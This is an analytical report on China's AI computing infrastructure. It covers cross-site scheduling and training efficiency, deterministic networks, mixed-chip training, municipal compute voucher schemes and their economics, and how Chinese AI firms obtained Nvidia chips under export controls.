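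Engineers at Liu's own institution, Purple Mountain Laboratories, complain about a rush of "so-called" scheduling platforms (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书*). They describe the typical one as an online shop that publishes prices and matches buyers with sellers but cannot dispatch a job. They write that China still has many small wells of computing power instead of one big pool.

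They have their own scheduler to promote, but the official figures support their claim. By August 2026 the national monitoring platform was connected to about 70 percent of the country's AI computing, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026). That would be about 1,530 EFLOPS of the June total. An earlier official report put the capacity the platform could schedule at 110 EFLOPS. Unless that figure has risen a lot since, the platform monitors about fourteen times as much capacity as it can schedule.

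### One job, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer in Hangzhou wants to adapt an open model to its own records, a job that takes 24 accelerators about three days. Zhou and colleagues think a national network is well suited to jobs of roughly this size.

The manufacturer must first describe the job, including the model, the number of chips, the location of the data and the deadline. The National Supercomputing Network, a separate state project, lets users do this in ordinary language. At its core node in Zhengzhou, a software agent breaks the request into tasks, picks models and assigns machines, according to Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026). The node began trial operation in February 2026 with 30,000 Chinese accelerators and had 60,000 by mid-April. The agent could spare a chemist from learning to configure a cluster, but a company training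 its own model will usually want more control.

Next, the scheduler has to match the job to chips and software. It needs a count of the free chips on each server, not just a total for each site. Twenty-four free accelerators spread over a dozen servers are much less useful than three fully free servers with eight each, because chips inside one server exchange data fastest. The scheduler also needs a software package built for that type of chip. The Purple Mountain system keeps a library of these packages and fills in the settings for each site.

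A plan that matches a job to available chips can become outdated within minutes. In one Purple Mountain test, the scheduler proposed a plan for a 24-chip job, but before accepting it, the engineers had another program take some of the chips. The deployment failed, and the job ran only after the scheduler evicted a less urgent one. This is easy to arrange in a laboratory, but when the sites belong to different companies, someone has to decide which customer's job to interrupt.

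Large cloud companies avoid much of this trouble because they own all their sites. *Task Scheduling in Geo-Distributed Computing* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes one system, MAST, in which regional schedulers bid for each AI job based on how many machines they have free and how disruptive it would be to displace other work. A national scheduler would need the same information from firms that compete with one another. *Intelligence-Endogenous Management Platform for Computing and Network Convergence* (Hong, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the government or an alliance of companies run the central servers and that each owner's site register as a worker. The prototype handled short web-style tasks, which a scheduler can place one at a time. Training jobs hold many chips for days, so a bad placement wastes more computing time.

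The third step is moving the data. China's test network for this, CENI, links 40 cities with more than 55,000 kilometres of fibre. According to China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025), in December 2025 it carried 72 terabytes of telescope data from Guizhou to Hubei in 1.6 hours, compared with 699 days on the ordinary internet. The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because 699 days implies a connection of about 9.5 megabits a second, slower than many home connections. A leased line of 10 gigabits a second would have moved the same data in 16 hours.

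China Telecom's scheduling platform, Xirang, now operates in Guizhou, which has direct lines to 24 cities. A member of the Guizhou team claimed on 环球网, a Chinese news site, that a company in the Guangdong region could send a petabyte to Guizhou in a few minutes. Sending that much data even in five minutes would require a link of about 27 terabits a second, which hardly any customer would rent. The bigger obstacle for the Hangzhou manufacturer may be trust, as Zhou and colleagues write that many companies do not want to send their data to a public cloud.

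A job that fits inside one site is easy to execute, because the site runs it like any local job. A job split across sites has to start at all of them at the same moment. Two such jobs might each need chips in both Qingyang and Hangzhou. If one has secured its chips in Qingyang and the other in Hangzhou, both wait forever while the chips they hold stand idle. The Purple Mountain design prevents this with one global queue that every site's own queue must follow. If one site later evicts its part of a job, all the others have to release theirs. A private operator that agrees to these rules gives up a good deal of control.

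Finally, the network needs a way to measure and bill for computing. Jiuzhang bills by the "degree", named after the Chinese word for a kilowatt-hour. One degree is 312 TFLOPS for one hour, so an H100 at full speed supplies about 3.2 degrees an hour. Jiuzhang's chairman, Fang Lei, told China Securities Journal that customers therefore pay for the computing they use, not for idle hardware. China Telecom's cloud business uses a different unit, which multiplies a chip's speed by its bandwidth and changes with the task. Li and colleagues at KunlunMeta found at least five incompatible uses of the term "standard compute unit".

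The billing unit determines who loses money when a job running across several data centres stalls. If the customer pays by the hour, it pays for chips that sit idle because of a slow link. If it pays by the calculation, the owner of the idle chips earns nothing from them during the stall, even if another owner's site caused it.

By late 2026, the national platform could monitor sites and dispatch work to a small share of them. The Zhengzhou node handled jobs from description to execution. As far as Xinhua's account shows, it ran them mostly on its own large cluster, and the account does not cover billing. China Telecom could move data and place jobs, and Jiuzhang already billed by use in the centres it owned or managed. No one seems to have joined all five steps across many independent owners. Zhou and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that nobody had yet built a system that could spread a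 training job across sites with different owners, chips and locations without the user having to consider which sites it ran on.

### Why inference is easy to pool

A chatbot request and its answer are usually a few kilobytes of text each. Because each request can be processed separately, a scheduler can send one to Guizhou and the next to Inner Mongolia.

Each site needs its own copy of the model. A model with 100 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line delivers in under three minutes. After that, the line carries very little traffic. Engineers have to adapt the software to each type of chip, but only once per model.

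A long conversation builds up temporary data on the machine that handles it, so later messages should go to the same site, or a new site has to process the whole text again. A model too big for one server also needs fast links inside the site, but neither constraint requires a new national network.

Training needs far more communication, because the chips have to combine their results after each step. Inside a single site, they do this over very fast links. *Cloud-based intelligent computing center ten-thousand card cluster innovation and practice* (2024) describes a cluster of 18,432 Chinese accelerators that combined results at more than 280 gigabits (35 gigabytes) a second. The CENI engineers reserved 50 gigabits a second for the whole transfer when they demonstrated their long-distance link.

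### How much time the exchange costs

Take two sites that each hold a full copy of a model. Each trains its copy on half of the data, and from time to time they exchange updates and merge them. The share of time that the chips spend computing is

E = T / (T + S/(B × H))

where T is the computing time per step, S the amount of data each site sends, B the speed of the link and H the number of steps between exchanges.

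For 100 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, S is 1.6 terabits. A link of 400 gigabits a second carries that in 4 seconds. If a step takes 20 seconds, the sites compute for 20 seconds out of every 24, and E is 83 percent. If they exchange updates only once every 100 steps, the 4 seconds spread over 2,000 seconds of computing and E rises to 99.8 percent. Slower links give very different results:

| Link speed | Time to send one update | E with an exchange every step | E with an exchange every 100 steps |
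|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gb/s | 160 seconds | 11 percent | 93 percent |
| 50 Gb/s | 32 seconds | 38 percent | 98 percent |
| 400 Gb/s | 4 seconds | 83 percent | 99.8 percent |

At 38 percent efficiency, adding a second site slows the job down. The two sites need 52 seconds per step, while one site processing both halves of the data alone would need 40. Linking two equal sites speeds up the job only if E is above 50 percent. On the 10-gigabit line with an exchange every step, the pair would take four and a half times as long as one site alone.

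The formula assumes that both sites finish each step together, that the link carries traffic at full speed in both directions, and that the chips stop computing while they wait. It leaves out the travel time of light, which is only 10 milliseconds over 2,000 kilometres. Software can send part of an update while the chips work on something else, which raises E. Compressing the update has the same effect as a faster link. The link matters more as clusters become more powerful, because T shrinks while the transfer takes as long as before, and this lowers E. If each site doubled its chips and cut the step to 10 seconds, E at 400 gigabits with an exchange every step would fall from 83 to 71 percent.

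Exchanging updates less often can make the model worse, which the table does not account for. Between exchanges, the two copies learn from different data and drift apart, and a merged copy may be less good than one that had seen all the data in order. The developer may then need extra steps to reach the same quality. If rare exchanges required 5 percent more steps, efficiency would be about 95 percent instead of 99.8. Rare exchanges would still be more efficient than exchanging every step on the 400-gigabit link, as long as they required less than about 20 percent more steps.

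Researchers have been trying to keep that penalty small. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, from 2023, lets each group of machines take hundreds of training steps alone before merging its results with the others. On small models, it matched ordinary training while communicating about 500 times less. That result may not hold in a frontier run, where a slight loss of quality could waste months of computing.

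Chinese researchers are also working on asynchronous training, in which each site sends its update when it is ready, so a slow site no longer holds up a fast one. *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for clusters with different hardware. Several of the researchers work at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In asynchronous training, a late update is based on an old version of the model and may push the current one in the wrong direction. Updates from the slower site are more out of date when the sites differ more in speed.

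### The test behind the 98 percent

In his *Qiushi* article, which Ginger River Review translated, Liu wrote that Chinese tests of training large models across 2,000 kilometres had reached 98 percent of the efficiency of a single site. The figure very probably comes from the experiments that Zhou and colleagues published in August 2025. They work at Liu's laboratory and report the same distance and result.

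Researchers trained a model with 101 billion parameters on 24 Nvidia H20s, split between clusters they labelled Qingyang and Hangzhou. The route between the clusters included at least 2,000 kilometres of fibre. The researchers do not state the speed of the link in the main runs. The 24 H20s have less rated computing power than four H100s.

The engineers split the model into six consecutive groups of layers and placed some of the groups in each city. Only the results passed from one group to the next had to cross the long link. This method, called pipeline parallelism, sends far less data than keeping a full copy of the model at each site and exchanging all the updates.

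| Set-up | Text sequences per step | Seconds per step | Efficiency against one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 30 | 60.7 | 100 percent |
| Two sites | 30 | 68.4 | 89 percent |
| Two sites, sending while computing | 30 | 64.4 | 94 percent |
| One site, larger batch | 128 | 210.4 | 100 percent |
| Two sites, larger batch | 128 | 214.8 | 98 percent |

The 98 percent comes from the last row. An assembly line wastes time while it fills at the start of a step and empties at the end, and a long link makes this worse. With more sequences in each step, the chips spend a larger share of the time working at full speed. (The settings list says that sending while computing was switched off in this run. The extra delay was only 4.4 seconds, close to the 3.7 seconds with that feature on, so the list is probably wrong.)

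This result is real, and the batch of 128 sequences is fair because it comes to about 2 million tokens, a normal amount for a training step. It is unclear whether the result would hold for a frontier model.

Traffic between sites would not be the first problem. Based on the model's standard dimensions, each site had to send about 17 gigabytes per step in the best run, an average of 0.6 gigabits a second. A developer could use 10,000 chips in the same way by running 417 such assembly lines side by side. Together they would need about 270 gigabits a second in each direction, which is expensive but possible.

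But if every line still handled 128 sequences, each step would use about 875 million tokens. Developers of large models normally use a few million to tens of millions, because beyond a certain point a bigger batch uses more computing without teaching the model much more. With 60 million tokens spread over 417 lines, each line would get only nine sequences. Extrapolating from the Purple Mountain timings gives an efficiency of about 89 percent in that case. Faster chips would probably reduce it further, since they finish computing sooner while part of the network delay stays the same. This is only a rough guide, because a larger model would need a different arrangement altogether, but it suggests that the 98 percent figure should not be applied to a run hundreds of times bigger.

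In December 2025, Liu said that a model with about 100 billion parameters took some 16 seconds per step on CENI, according to Science and Technology Daily's *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (2025). That is much faster than the runs in the table, so he was probably describing a different set-up, and the results may be newer.

China Telecom has worked at a more useful scale. It trained a model with 177 billion parameters on 1,024 accelerator chips across 500 kilometres of installed fibre, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*. It used 43 times as many chips as the Purple Mountain test but covered a quarter of the distance. The chip count is still about a tenth of the 10,000 that CAICT considers necessary for training a large foundation model from scratch. Zhou and colleagues complain that the industry has announced many long-distance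 tests but disclosed very little about how they worked.

### Lost packets and competing traffic

Networks split data into packets, and a busy network drops some of them. Liu wrote that on traditional networks, losing more than 0.5 percent of packets halves the efficiency of a transfer, and that almost nothing gets through when the loss exceeds 1 percent.

Such small losses do so much damage because the chips in AI clusters usually communicate by remote direct memory access (RDMA), writing straight into another machine's memory. RDMA is very fast, but engineers designed it for short links that rarely lose data. In its simplest form, when a packet goes missing, the sender resends that packet and everything after it.

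On a long link, a lost packet can force the sender to resend a lot of data. A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres and back. At 400 gigabits a second, the sender transmits another gigabyte, or about 250,000 packets of 4 kilobytes, before it can detect a loss. If the network lost only one packet in 100,000, the sender would spend more than two-thirds of its time resending data. This is why an earlier Purple Mountain white paper, which Huawei and China Mobile subsidiaries helped to write, set zero packet loss as a requirement for linking AI data centres (黄, 汪 and colleagues, 2024).

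One remedy is to put a gateway at each end of the link. Each gateway keeps a copy of every packet it sends until the other confirms its arrival, and resends only the packets that go missing. The other remedy is to reserve capacity so that other people's traffic cannot crowd out the job. Chinese engineers call this a deterministic network, and it is the core of Liu's "high-speed rail for computing power".

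Reserving capacity protects against interference. When Zhou and colleagues flooded their link with other traffic during a training run, the time per step rose from 68 to 171 seconds. With reserved capacity, the same interference raised it only to 70. In the CENI demonstration, a reserved channel kept its 50 gigabits a second under interference, while an ordinary channel fell from 42 to less than 1.

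Zhang (2025) reports in *China’s ‘high-speed rail for computers’ will boost AI development* that CENI achieved zero packet loss and delays under 20 microseconds. This figure cannot be the full travel time between cities, because light travels only about 4 kilometres through fibre in 20 microseconds. It may be the variation in delay, which matters for synchronising machines.

When one customer reserves capacity, others cannot use it, even while that customer's chips are busy computing and have nothing to send. These tests do not account for this idle capacity. A frontier developer could afford to reserve capacity more easily than the small firms that the national network is supposed to serve. The government is paying for some of the research. In 2025 the MIIT invited companies to apply for support to develop 22 computing technologies by 2026. CSET's translation of the notice, *Computing Power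 Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign* (2025), lists links between data centres among the priorities.

### Mixed chips and mixed software

China's spare accelerators come from many makers, so a joint job would often have to combine several types. The most obvious difficulty is that the chips run at different speeds. If a developer divides a job equally between 100 fast chips and 100 that run at half the speed, the fast chips are idle half the time. The 200 chips then do no more work than the 100 fast ones would have done alone.

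The developer can fix this by giving the slow chips less work, which in an assembly-line arrangement means fewer layers of the model. But a chip that calculates quickly may have little memory, and one with plenty of memory may have slow connections, so the best division of work also depends on the model. If the scheduler replaces some of the chips halfway through, someone has to work out the division again.

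Differences in software can be harder to fix than differences in speed. Each chipmaker supplies its own versions of the basic calculations and its own library for sending data between chips. If two libraries can't exchange data directly, the data has to go through the servers' ordinary processors. Small differences in rounding can also make it hard to tell a harmless discrepancy from a fault. *H2*, a paper on training across more than 1,000 chips from several makers, attributes the poor performance of standard training software to differences in software, communication libraries and hardware.

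In a small test, Zhou and colleagues added four BI150 cards from the Chinese designer Iluvatar CoreX to their 24 H20s and trained the 101-billion-parameter model on both types across two sites. Each training step took 54.5 seconds, compared with 64.4 for the H20s alone across two sites. Training was about 18 percent faster with a sixth more cards, a good result, though the engineers also changed how they divided the model.

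The mixture's reported efficiency of 95 percent is its output per card compared with H20s at one site, counting a BI150 as equal to an H20. It therefore doesn't show how much of the BI150s' own speed the job used. The test also included only one kind of Chinese chip, in a single well-prepared group. A national pool would contain many kinds, with different software versions and different people maintaining them.

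Zhou and colleagues mention that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, with China Telecom and China Unicom, also announced mixed-chip training across 1,500 kilometres in 2025. This announcement and the work on 1,000-chip clusters make it fairly clear that mixed training is technically possible, but it is much less clear that a developer with enough chips of one kind would ever choose it.

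### What a link can add

Linking sites is most useful when their owners need their chips at different times. If one company needs 100 accelerators by day and 20 at night, and another needs the reverse, they need 200 in total if each uses only its own. With a good scheduler, they could share 120. This doesn't require running one job across several sites or building a special network. It works best for inference, adapting small models and other jobs that fit inside one site. Zhou and colleagues have these jobs in mind, and they call training frontier models a game for a few players.

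Outside China, the largest AI developers want to link data centres because they are running out of power, cooling and space at single sites, and Nvidia has added training across several data centres to its software for this reason. These developers want to join large clusters of good chips, while China's planners would often be joining small clusters of chips that are in little demand.

More ambitiously, Liu's network could in principle combine sites to provide computing power for frontier training that no single Chinese site can offer. Ten thousand Ascend 910Bs equal about 3,800 H100s on paper. At 83 percent efficiency, 32 clusters of that size would match 100,000 H100s, and China has 52 sites with more than 10,000 accelerators each. Raising efficiency to 98 percent would reduce the number of clusters needed only to 27.

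The published tests joined only two sites, and Zhou and colleagues expect developers of frontier models to use no more than three, to keep the system manageable. An official could order the 32 owners to hand over their clusters to one developer, but the chatbots and factories that had been using those clusters would then need other chips. A senior vice president of the accelerator designer Moore Threads said in a July 2026 interview that demand for computing already exceeded supply (杨, 2026, *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*). If all the good chips are already in use, a network can only reallocate them among users.

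Installing new chips together is simpler than linking them over a long-distance network. At the same exhibition Huawei showed a machine that links 1,024 Ascend 950s over short, fast connections, and the Zhengzhou node put 60,000 accelerators in one place. Zhou and colleagues remark that a developer who cannot find enough chips at one site will try to move the servers to the same city before resorting to training over a long link. Planners who can influence where state-funded data centres put their accelerators could avoid much of the need to move servers or train over long links by placing the accelerators together from the start.

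## Compute vouchers and state-backed marketplaces

Some companies cannot afford to rent accelerators, even when well-connected data centres have idle ones. Many Chinese local governments therefore pay part of the bill with compute vouchers. The authorities also run online marketplaces where customers can look for suppliers.

Chengdu announced the first compute voucher scheme in 2023, worth up to 10 million yuan a year in total, according to OpenGov Asia's *Revolutionising AI and High Performance Computing* (2023). After a meeting in December 2023, the NDRC recommended vouchers to other places in its guidance for East Data, West Computing, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas*. Press reports in 2024 counted at least 17 cities with vouchers, typically worth 1–2 million yuan (140,000–280,000 dollars). By 2026 the most generous cities were offering a single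 user 10 million yuan or more.

### From application to repayment

Shenzhen's scheme works most like an actual voucher. According to the city's guide for suppliers, a supplier needs a telecom licence, a system that logs use, and at least 300 PFLOPS in FP16 (about 300 H100s) to join the approved list. A company, university or research institute in Shenzhen then signs a contract with an approved supplier and sends it to the city's science and technology innovation bureau. The buyer must spend at least 500,000 yuan a year on computing.

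The bureau's application guide from late 2025 also requires accounts, a tax certificate, and proof that the project's leader and two other members are qualified and work full-time in Shenzhen. The bureau has 60 working days to check the documents, publish the result for objections and issue the voucher. The voucher covers up to half of the contract's value, or 60 percent for a firm less than a year old. No user can get more than 10 million yuan (about 1.5 million dollars) a year.

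The customer pays its own share and gives the voucher to the supplier, who redeems it after finishing the work. Under the Shenzhen innovation bureau's repayment rules (深圳市科技创新局, 2026), the supplier submits invoices, bank records and evidence of what the customer trained, then waits up to another 60 working days. The spring 2026 round accepted work completed as early as July 2024, so some suppliers may have waited well over a year for the city's share.

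Both guides allow inference only for testing the results of a training stage, so a start-up can use the voucher to build a chatbot but not to run it for customers.

The supplier and customer must be independent of each other, and 深圳市科技创新局's *2026年度深圳市训力券形式审查要点* bars any organisation from being both an approved supplier and a voucher holder. Without such rules, two colluding companies could invoice 1 million yuan of computing at 2 million. A 50 percent voucher would then cover the whole real price, and the supplier could refund the customer's half. Beijing tries to prevent this by requiring prices in line with the market.

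Customers in Shanghai rent computing power first and then claim part of the money back, either directly or through the supplier. 上海市经济信息化委 (2026), the commission that runs the scheme, planned four application rounds for the year. District officials check the paperwork, and an accounting firm audits the payments. Applicants must list every job, with start and end times to the second, and bring the log files so reviewers can open any of them on the spot.

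In the commission's sample form, a company rents 128 Nvidia A800s for 90 days, or 11,520 card-days, and uses 10,190 of them, which is 88 percent. Officials use this list to verify and calculate the subsidy, so customers have a reason to keep the chips busy. Shanghai therefore collects the chip-level figures that the national statistics lack, though only for subsidized jobs. (A log also cannot show whether a job was worth running.)

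### How the terms differ

Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of compute vouchers in July 2025, covering up to 30 percent of the cost of renting computing power, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). Under the full text of the measures, the city and its districts can together pay up to 100 percent of that cost for up to a year, with priority for small, early-stage firms.

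Beijing has changed its terms the most. Its 2025 rules covered up to 20 percent of an applicant's computing bill, capped at 30 million yuan, but a model-training project had to use at least 80 million yuan of computing to qualify. The 2026 rules divide applicants into four groups. Research institutes working on subjects such as robotics and AI for science can get half of their bill, up to 30 million yuan. Companies with selected industrial or software projects get 20 percent, up to 5 million. Open-source projects and newly registered models get less but have no minimum bill. A company that spent 80 million yuan on training could claim 16 million under the old rules and at most 5 million under the new ones.

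Chengdu's first vouchers could be used at two named local computing centres. By 2025, according to the trade news site Laoyaoba, the city's High-tech Zone district was offering 100 million yuan of its own, ten times the city's original total. Poorer places offer less. Jiangxi's provincial scheme, for example, which began in August 2026, pays up to 20 percent once a year and cuts the rate if approved claims exceed the budget.

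| Scheme | Highest share paid | Cap per user | Smallest eligible bill | Saving on a bill of 2 million yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 50 percent (60 for new firms) | 10 million yuan a year | 500,000 yuan a year | 1 million yuan (1.2 million) |
| Shanghai | 30 percent (100 for some early-stage firms) | None stated | None stated | 600,000 yuan (2 million) |
| Beijing, 2025, model training | 20 percent | 30 million yuan | 80 million yuan | Nothing |
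| Beijing, 2026, selected company projects | 20 percent | 5 million yuan | 20 million yuan | Nothing |
| Beijing, 2026, newly registered models | 10 percent | 300,000 yuan | None stated | 200,000 yuan |
| Chengdu High-tech Zone | Varies | 5 million yuan a year | None stated | Varies |
| Jiangxi | 20 percent | 1 million yuan a year | About 50,000 yuan | 400,000 yuan |

The rules in Shenzhen, Shanghai and Beijing don't give customers a higher subsidy rate for renting Chinese chips. Shanghai's audit form lists Nvidia's A100 and H100 as examples alongside the Ascend 910B, although both Nvidia chips fall under American export controls. Beijing won't subsidize equipment that national authorities consider unsafe or advise against, which could exclude some Nvidia chips without naming them.

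The extra subsidy for Chinese chips goes to suppliers instead. Shanghai pays up to 10 percent of the cost of building facilities with domestic technology. Beijing's E-Town development zone refunded cloud companies up to 10 percent of the price of Chinese AI servers they bought in 2024, under its award for domestic chips. This is a small incentive. A 10 percent refund on Huawei's Ascend 950PR would cover less than half of the chip's price increase between January and September 2026.

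### What a voucher can buy

The subsidy is whichever is smaller, the city's share of the bill or the cap:

subsidy = the lesser of (rate × bill) and cap

Suppose a company has a computing bill of 2 million yuan in a city that pays 40 percent, up to 500,000 yuan. Forty percent would be 800,000, so the cap applies and the company pays 1.5 million, a discount of only 25 percent. The company reaches the cap when its bill is 1.25 million yuan, and it pays full price for every hour it rents after that. A low cap therefore encourages a company to start renting, but doesn't encourage a heavy user to rent more.

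Training a leading model costs far more. At the September 2026 price, a cluster of 10,000 Ascend 910Cs, the size CAICT considers necessary, would cost about 1.1 billion yuan. If the chips last four years, a three-month training run uses up about 69 million yuan of their value, not counting electricity, networking, staff and failed experiments. The 500,000 yuan in the example would cover less than 1 percent of that, and Shenzhen's maximum of 10 million yuan would cover about 15 percent.

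This supports the Foreign Policy Research Institute's judgement that vouchers can pay for small specialised models or some of a start-up's inference, but not for large general-purpose models. Chengdu's High-tech Zone has a separate grant for large models, worth up to 30 million yuan for one with more than 100 billion parameters and leading performance in China. A developer that can train such a model has probably already found most of the money elsewhere.

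### Budgets and take-up

The published voucher budgets are small compared with the industry's spending. Shanghai's is 600 million yuan and the Chengdu zone's is 100 million. Hangzhou raised its yearly total to 250 million in 2024, and Xiamen set aside up to 50 million a year. E-Town offers 100 million a year, according to 北京经济技术开发区's *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026). Zhuhai's draft policy proposed up to 500 million, and Guangzhou's industry bureau (广州市工业和信息化局) proposed up to 100 million a year. Together these come to 1.7 billion yuan, about 5 percent of what Tencent alone spent on capital projects in the first quarter of 2026.

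The sum leaves out the city schemes in Beijing and Shenzhen. Shenzhen officials promised 4.5 billion yuan for 2025, according to 环球网's *深圳将发布人形机器人专项政策,企业最高可获得1000万元“训力券* (2025), but that figure covered all of the city's AI support.

A high cap can also let a few companies use up a budget quickly. One company can claim up to 20 million yuan a year from E-Town, so five large customers could take the whole budget of 100 million yuan.

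The main figure for take-up, from Beijing, is hard to believe. A city official said Beijing had paid more than 7 billion yuan in computing subsidies since 2023, helping nearly 100 companies cut their costs by more than 15 percent, according to CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's English-language service. That averages over 70 million yuan per company, more than two years of subsidies at the 2025 cap. If the subsidy covered about 15 percent of their costs, these companies spent around 47 billion yuan on computing, more than half of Tencent's capital spending for 2025.

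The total may include support other than vouchers. It may also be a translation error, because Chinese has a unit for 100 million, and 7 of those units is 700 million. A total of 700 million yuan would be about 7 million per company, which fits the rules much better.

### What the marketplaces sell

A compute exchange lists machines that belong to other companies, whereas a commercial cloud company rents out machines it operates, sets the price and is responsible when they fail. According to Xinhua, the national computing service platform had more than 10,000 enterprise users, 200 suppliers, 2,000 computing products and 300 AI models by September 2026. It was also connecting to platforms in all 31 of mainland China's provincial-level regions.

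Xinhua did not say how much these users had bought. A company that registered once to look at prices may count the same as one that rents a thousand chips every month. Chip-hours sold would be much better evidence that the platform brings idle machines into use.

Local platforms also cover only part of the supply. In early 2026, Shanghai's platform managed nearly 20 of the city's more than 120 EFLOPS, according to China Securities Journal. Owners of the remaining capacity presumably used it themselves, sold it directly or left it idle.

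Pricing is difficult because the chips differ so much. Shanghai's audit form has a separate line for each supplier and chip model, so each can have its own price, and the customer has to work out which is cheapest for a particular job. A common unit would make prices easier to compare, but each chip's price would then depend on what the unit was chosen to measure. If an hour on an H100 costs 10 yuan, an hour on an Ascend 910B is worth 3.8 yuan by peak speed and 7.4 yuan by KunlunMeta's tests on a mix of tasks. Owners of 910Bs would prefer the higher price, but even the lower one might be too much for a customer whose software runs badly on the chip.

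The listed supplier is responsible to the customer for delivery, unless the exchange has promised a replacement. A cloud company, by contrast, can often move a failed job to another of its own machines. The vouchers give suppliers some reason to deliver, since Shenzhen and Beijing pay only for completed work, but this does more to protect the cities' money than to ensure that customers' jobs finish on time.

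The state schemes and the commercial clouds overlap. On 天翼云, China Telecom's cloud service, the scheduling platform automatically deducts vouchers from each bill, choosing the most valuable one if the customer has several. This applies only to pay-as-you-go computing, which suits short jobs better than long training runs on reserved machines. Beijing is trying a similar system for open-source projects, in which Alibaba, Baidu and other platforms send the city their usage records and the city pays the developers without a separate application.

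Fang Lei of Jiuzhang thinks the state should only build the network that makes such trading possible. He told China Securities Journal that customers will build their own systems for combining suppliers because they care most about cost, and that competition will bring prices down. Fang is a supplier himself, so a central scheduler that chose suppliers for his customers would threaten his business. But he has a point, because customers know their own deadlines and software far better than the operators of a government platform can.

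### More computing or higher prices

A voucher can mobilize capacity only where a supplier has usable machines idle. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 accelerators and rents out 300 of them at 10 yuan an hour each. A 30 percent voucher cuts the price customers pay to 7 yuan, and they rent 450. This puts 150 more chips to work, but the city pays 3 yuan an hour on all 450, including the 300 that customers would have rented anyway. It spends 1,350 yuan an hour, or 9 yuan for each additional chip, which is close to the 10 yuan it would pay to rent those chips itself.

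If customers already rent all 1,000 chips, the same voucher adds nothing. A customer who was willing to pay 10 yuan can now bid 14.29, because the city will cover 30 percent of it. When every customer has a voucher, competition pushes the price up to that level:

new price = old price ÷ (1 − share paid by the voucher)

The customers still pay 10 yuan, the supplier keeps the subsidy, and no more chips are in use than before. When only some customers have vouchers, they outbid the others and get chips the others would have used. Higher prices would normally lead suppliers to buy more accelerators, but few were available in 2026.

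China had both situations at once. Tang Daosheng of Tencent said in June 2026 that the company had never had quite enough computing power and that the shortage was holding back a surge in use. CAICT had written in September 2025 that the gap between supply and demand was widening. The critics are therefore right that vouchers cannot relieve the shortage of good chips near customers. In Shenzhen and Shanghai, vouchers probably affect who gets the chips more than how many are in use.

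Vouchers for particular underused sites have a better chance of filling idle machines, provided the customers' software runs on them. Chengdu's original scheme sent customers to two local centres, and Zhuhai's draft required customers to buy through the city's own platform. Yuzhong, a district of Chongqing, calls its support an "absorption" subsidy, a word that Chinese officials also use for surplus electricity. Such schemes can also keep a badly planned data centre going by paying people to use it.

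Timing also weakens the incentive. Beijing's 2026 scheme pays for computing that suppliers delivered as early as September 2025, before companies could have read the rules. In Jiangxi, a customer does not know its final discount when it signs the contract, because the rate depends on how many others claim.

Cities also subsidize computing to attract companies from elsewhere. Xinhua's weekly magazine *Outlook* found in spring 2026 that one southern city's subsidy cap was ten times that of a north-eastern provincial capital, and that some places let companies combine subsidies from several levels of government. A software company from Jiangsu told the magazine that it had set up a joint venture in Shanghai, where the city offered subsidies and found it a computing partner. Shanghai benefited, but the country as a whole may have gained no computing. *Outlook* warned that the competition was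 encouraging wasteful investment and suggested that local governments spend less on computing and more on finding uses for it.

The best defence of vouchers is that they spread AI to more companies. The Foreign Policy Research Institute cites its fellow Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a country may gain more from using a general technology across its economy than from being first to invent it. On this view, moving 100 chips from one large internet company to 20 small manufacturers is worthwhile even though it adds no computing, because 20 firms learn to use AI. This is plausible, but it depends on the vouchers' terms. Xiamen accepts yearly bills as low as 50,000 yuan, while Beijing's 80-million-yuan minimum in 2025 excluded practically every small firm. Chongqing's target of more than 10,000 companies using computing by 2027 measures how far AI spreads, but not whether the companies benefit.

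Many small firms do not need to rent accelerators, because they can pay to use a model that someone else runs. In 2025 Shanghai set aside 300 million yuan for "model vouchers" that cover up to half the cost of doing this. It now also calls them token vouchers. In July 2026 E-Town opened a platform that applies a subsidy of up to 65 percent as soon as a company buys model services, according to Beijing E-Town (2026). These vouchers also add to demand for scarce chips. But the company running the model can serve many small customers from the same accelerators, while a small firm that rents its own may leave them idle for much of the day.

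## How Chinese AI companies scaled under export controls

The companies behind China's best-known AI models needed far more compute than vouchers could buy, and most of the compute they have disclosed came from Nvidia chips. They bought some of these chips before the export controls, legally bought weaker versions afterwards, and rented others abroad. Smugglers also brought in an unknown number of banned chips. In 2026 Chinese accelerators handled a larger share of inference, but few developers have shown that they trained a large model on Chinese chips alone.

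### Where the chips came from

DeepSeek began with the computers of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades shares by algorithm. Liang Wenfeng founded both companies. High-Flyer had assembled about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the first broad export controls of October 2022, and there is no sign that any ministry asked it to. A 2024 paper by DeepSeek engineers describes the cluster.

After the 2022 rules barred the A100 and H100 from China, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to comply. An H800 does AI calculations as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered about 100,000 A800s for that year, worth $1 billion, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. The US barred the A800 and H800 as well in October 2023, but Chinese companies could still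 use the ones they had. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a model it released in July 2025, on H800s, according to its technical report.

The H20 came next. The chip-research firm SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell more than a million in China in 2024, and the research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance bought about 230,000 Nvidia chips that year. Nvidia's accounts show 4.6 billion dollars of H20 sales in the quarter to April 2025, or some 380,000 chips at about 12,000 dollars each. Washington's licence requirement and Beijing's pressure on buyers then cut sales to about 50 million dollars in the quarter to October 2025. By May 2026, no H200 chips had entered China under the licences issued that year.

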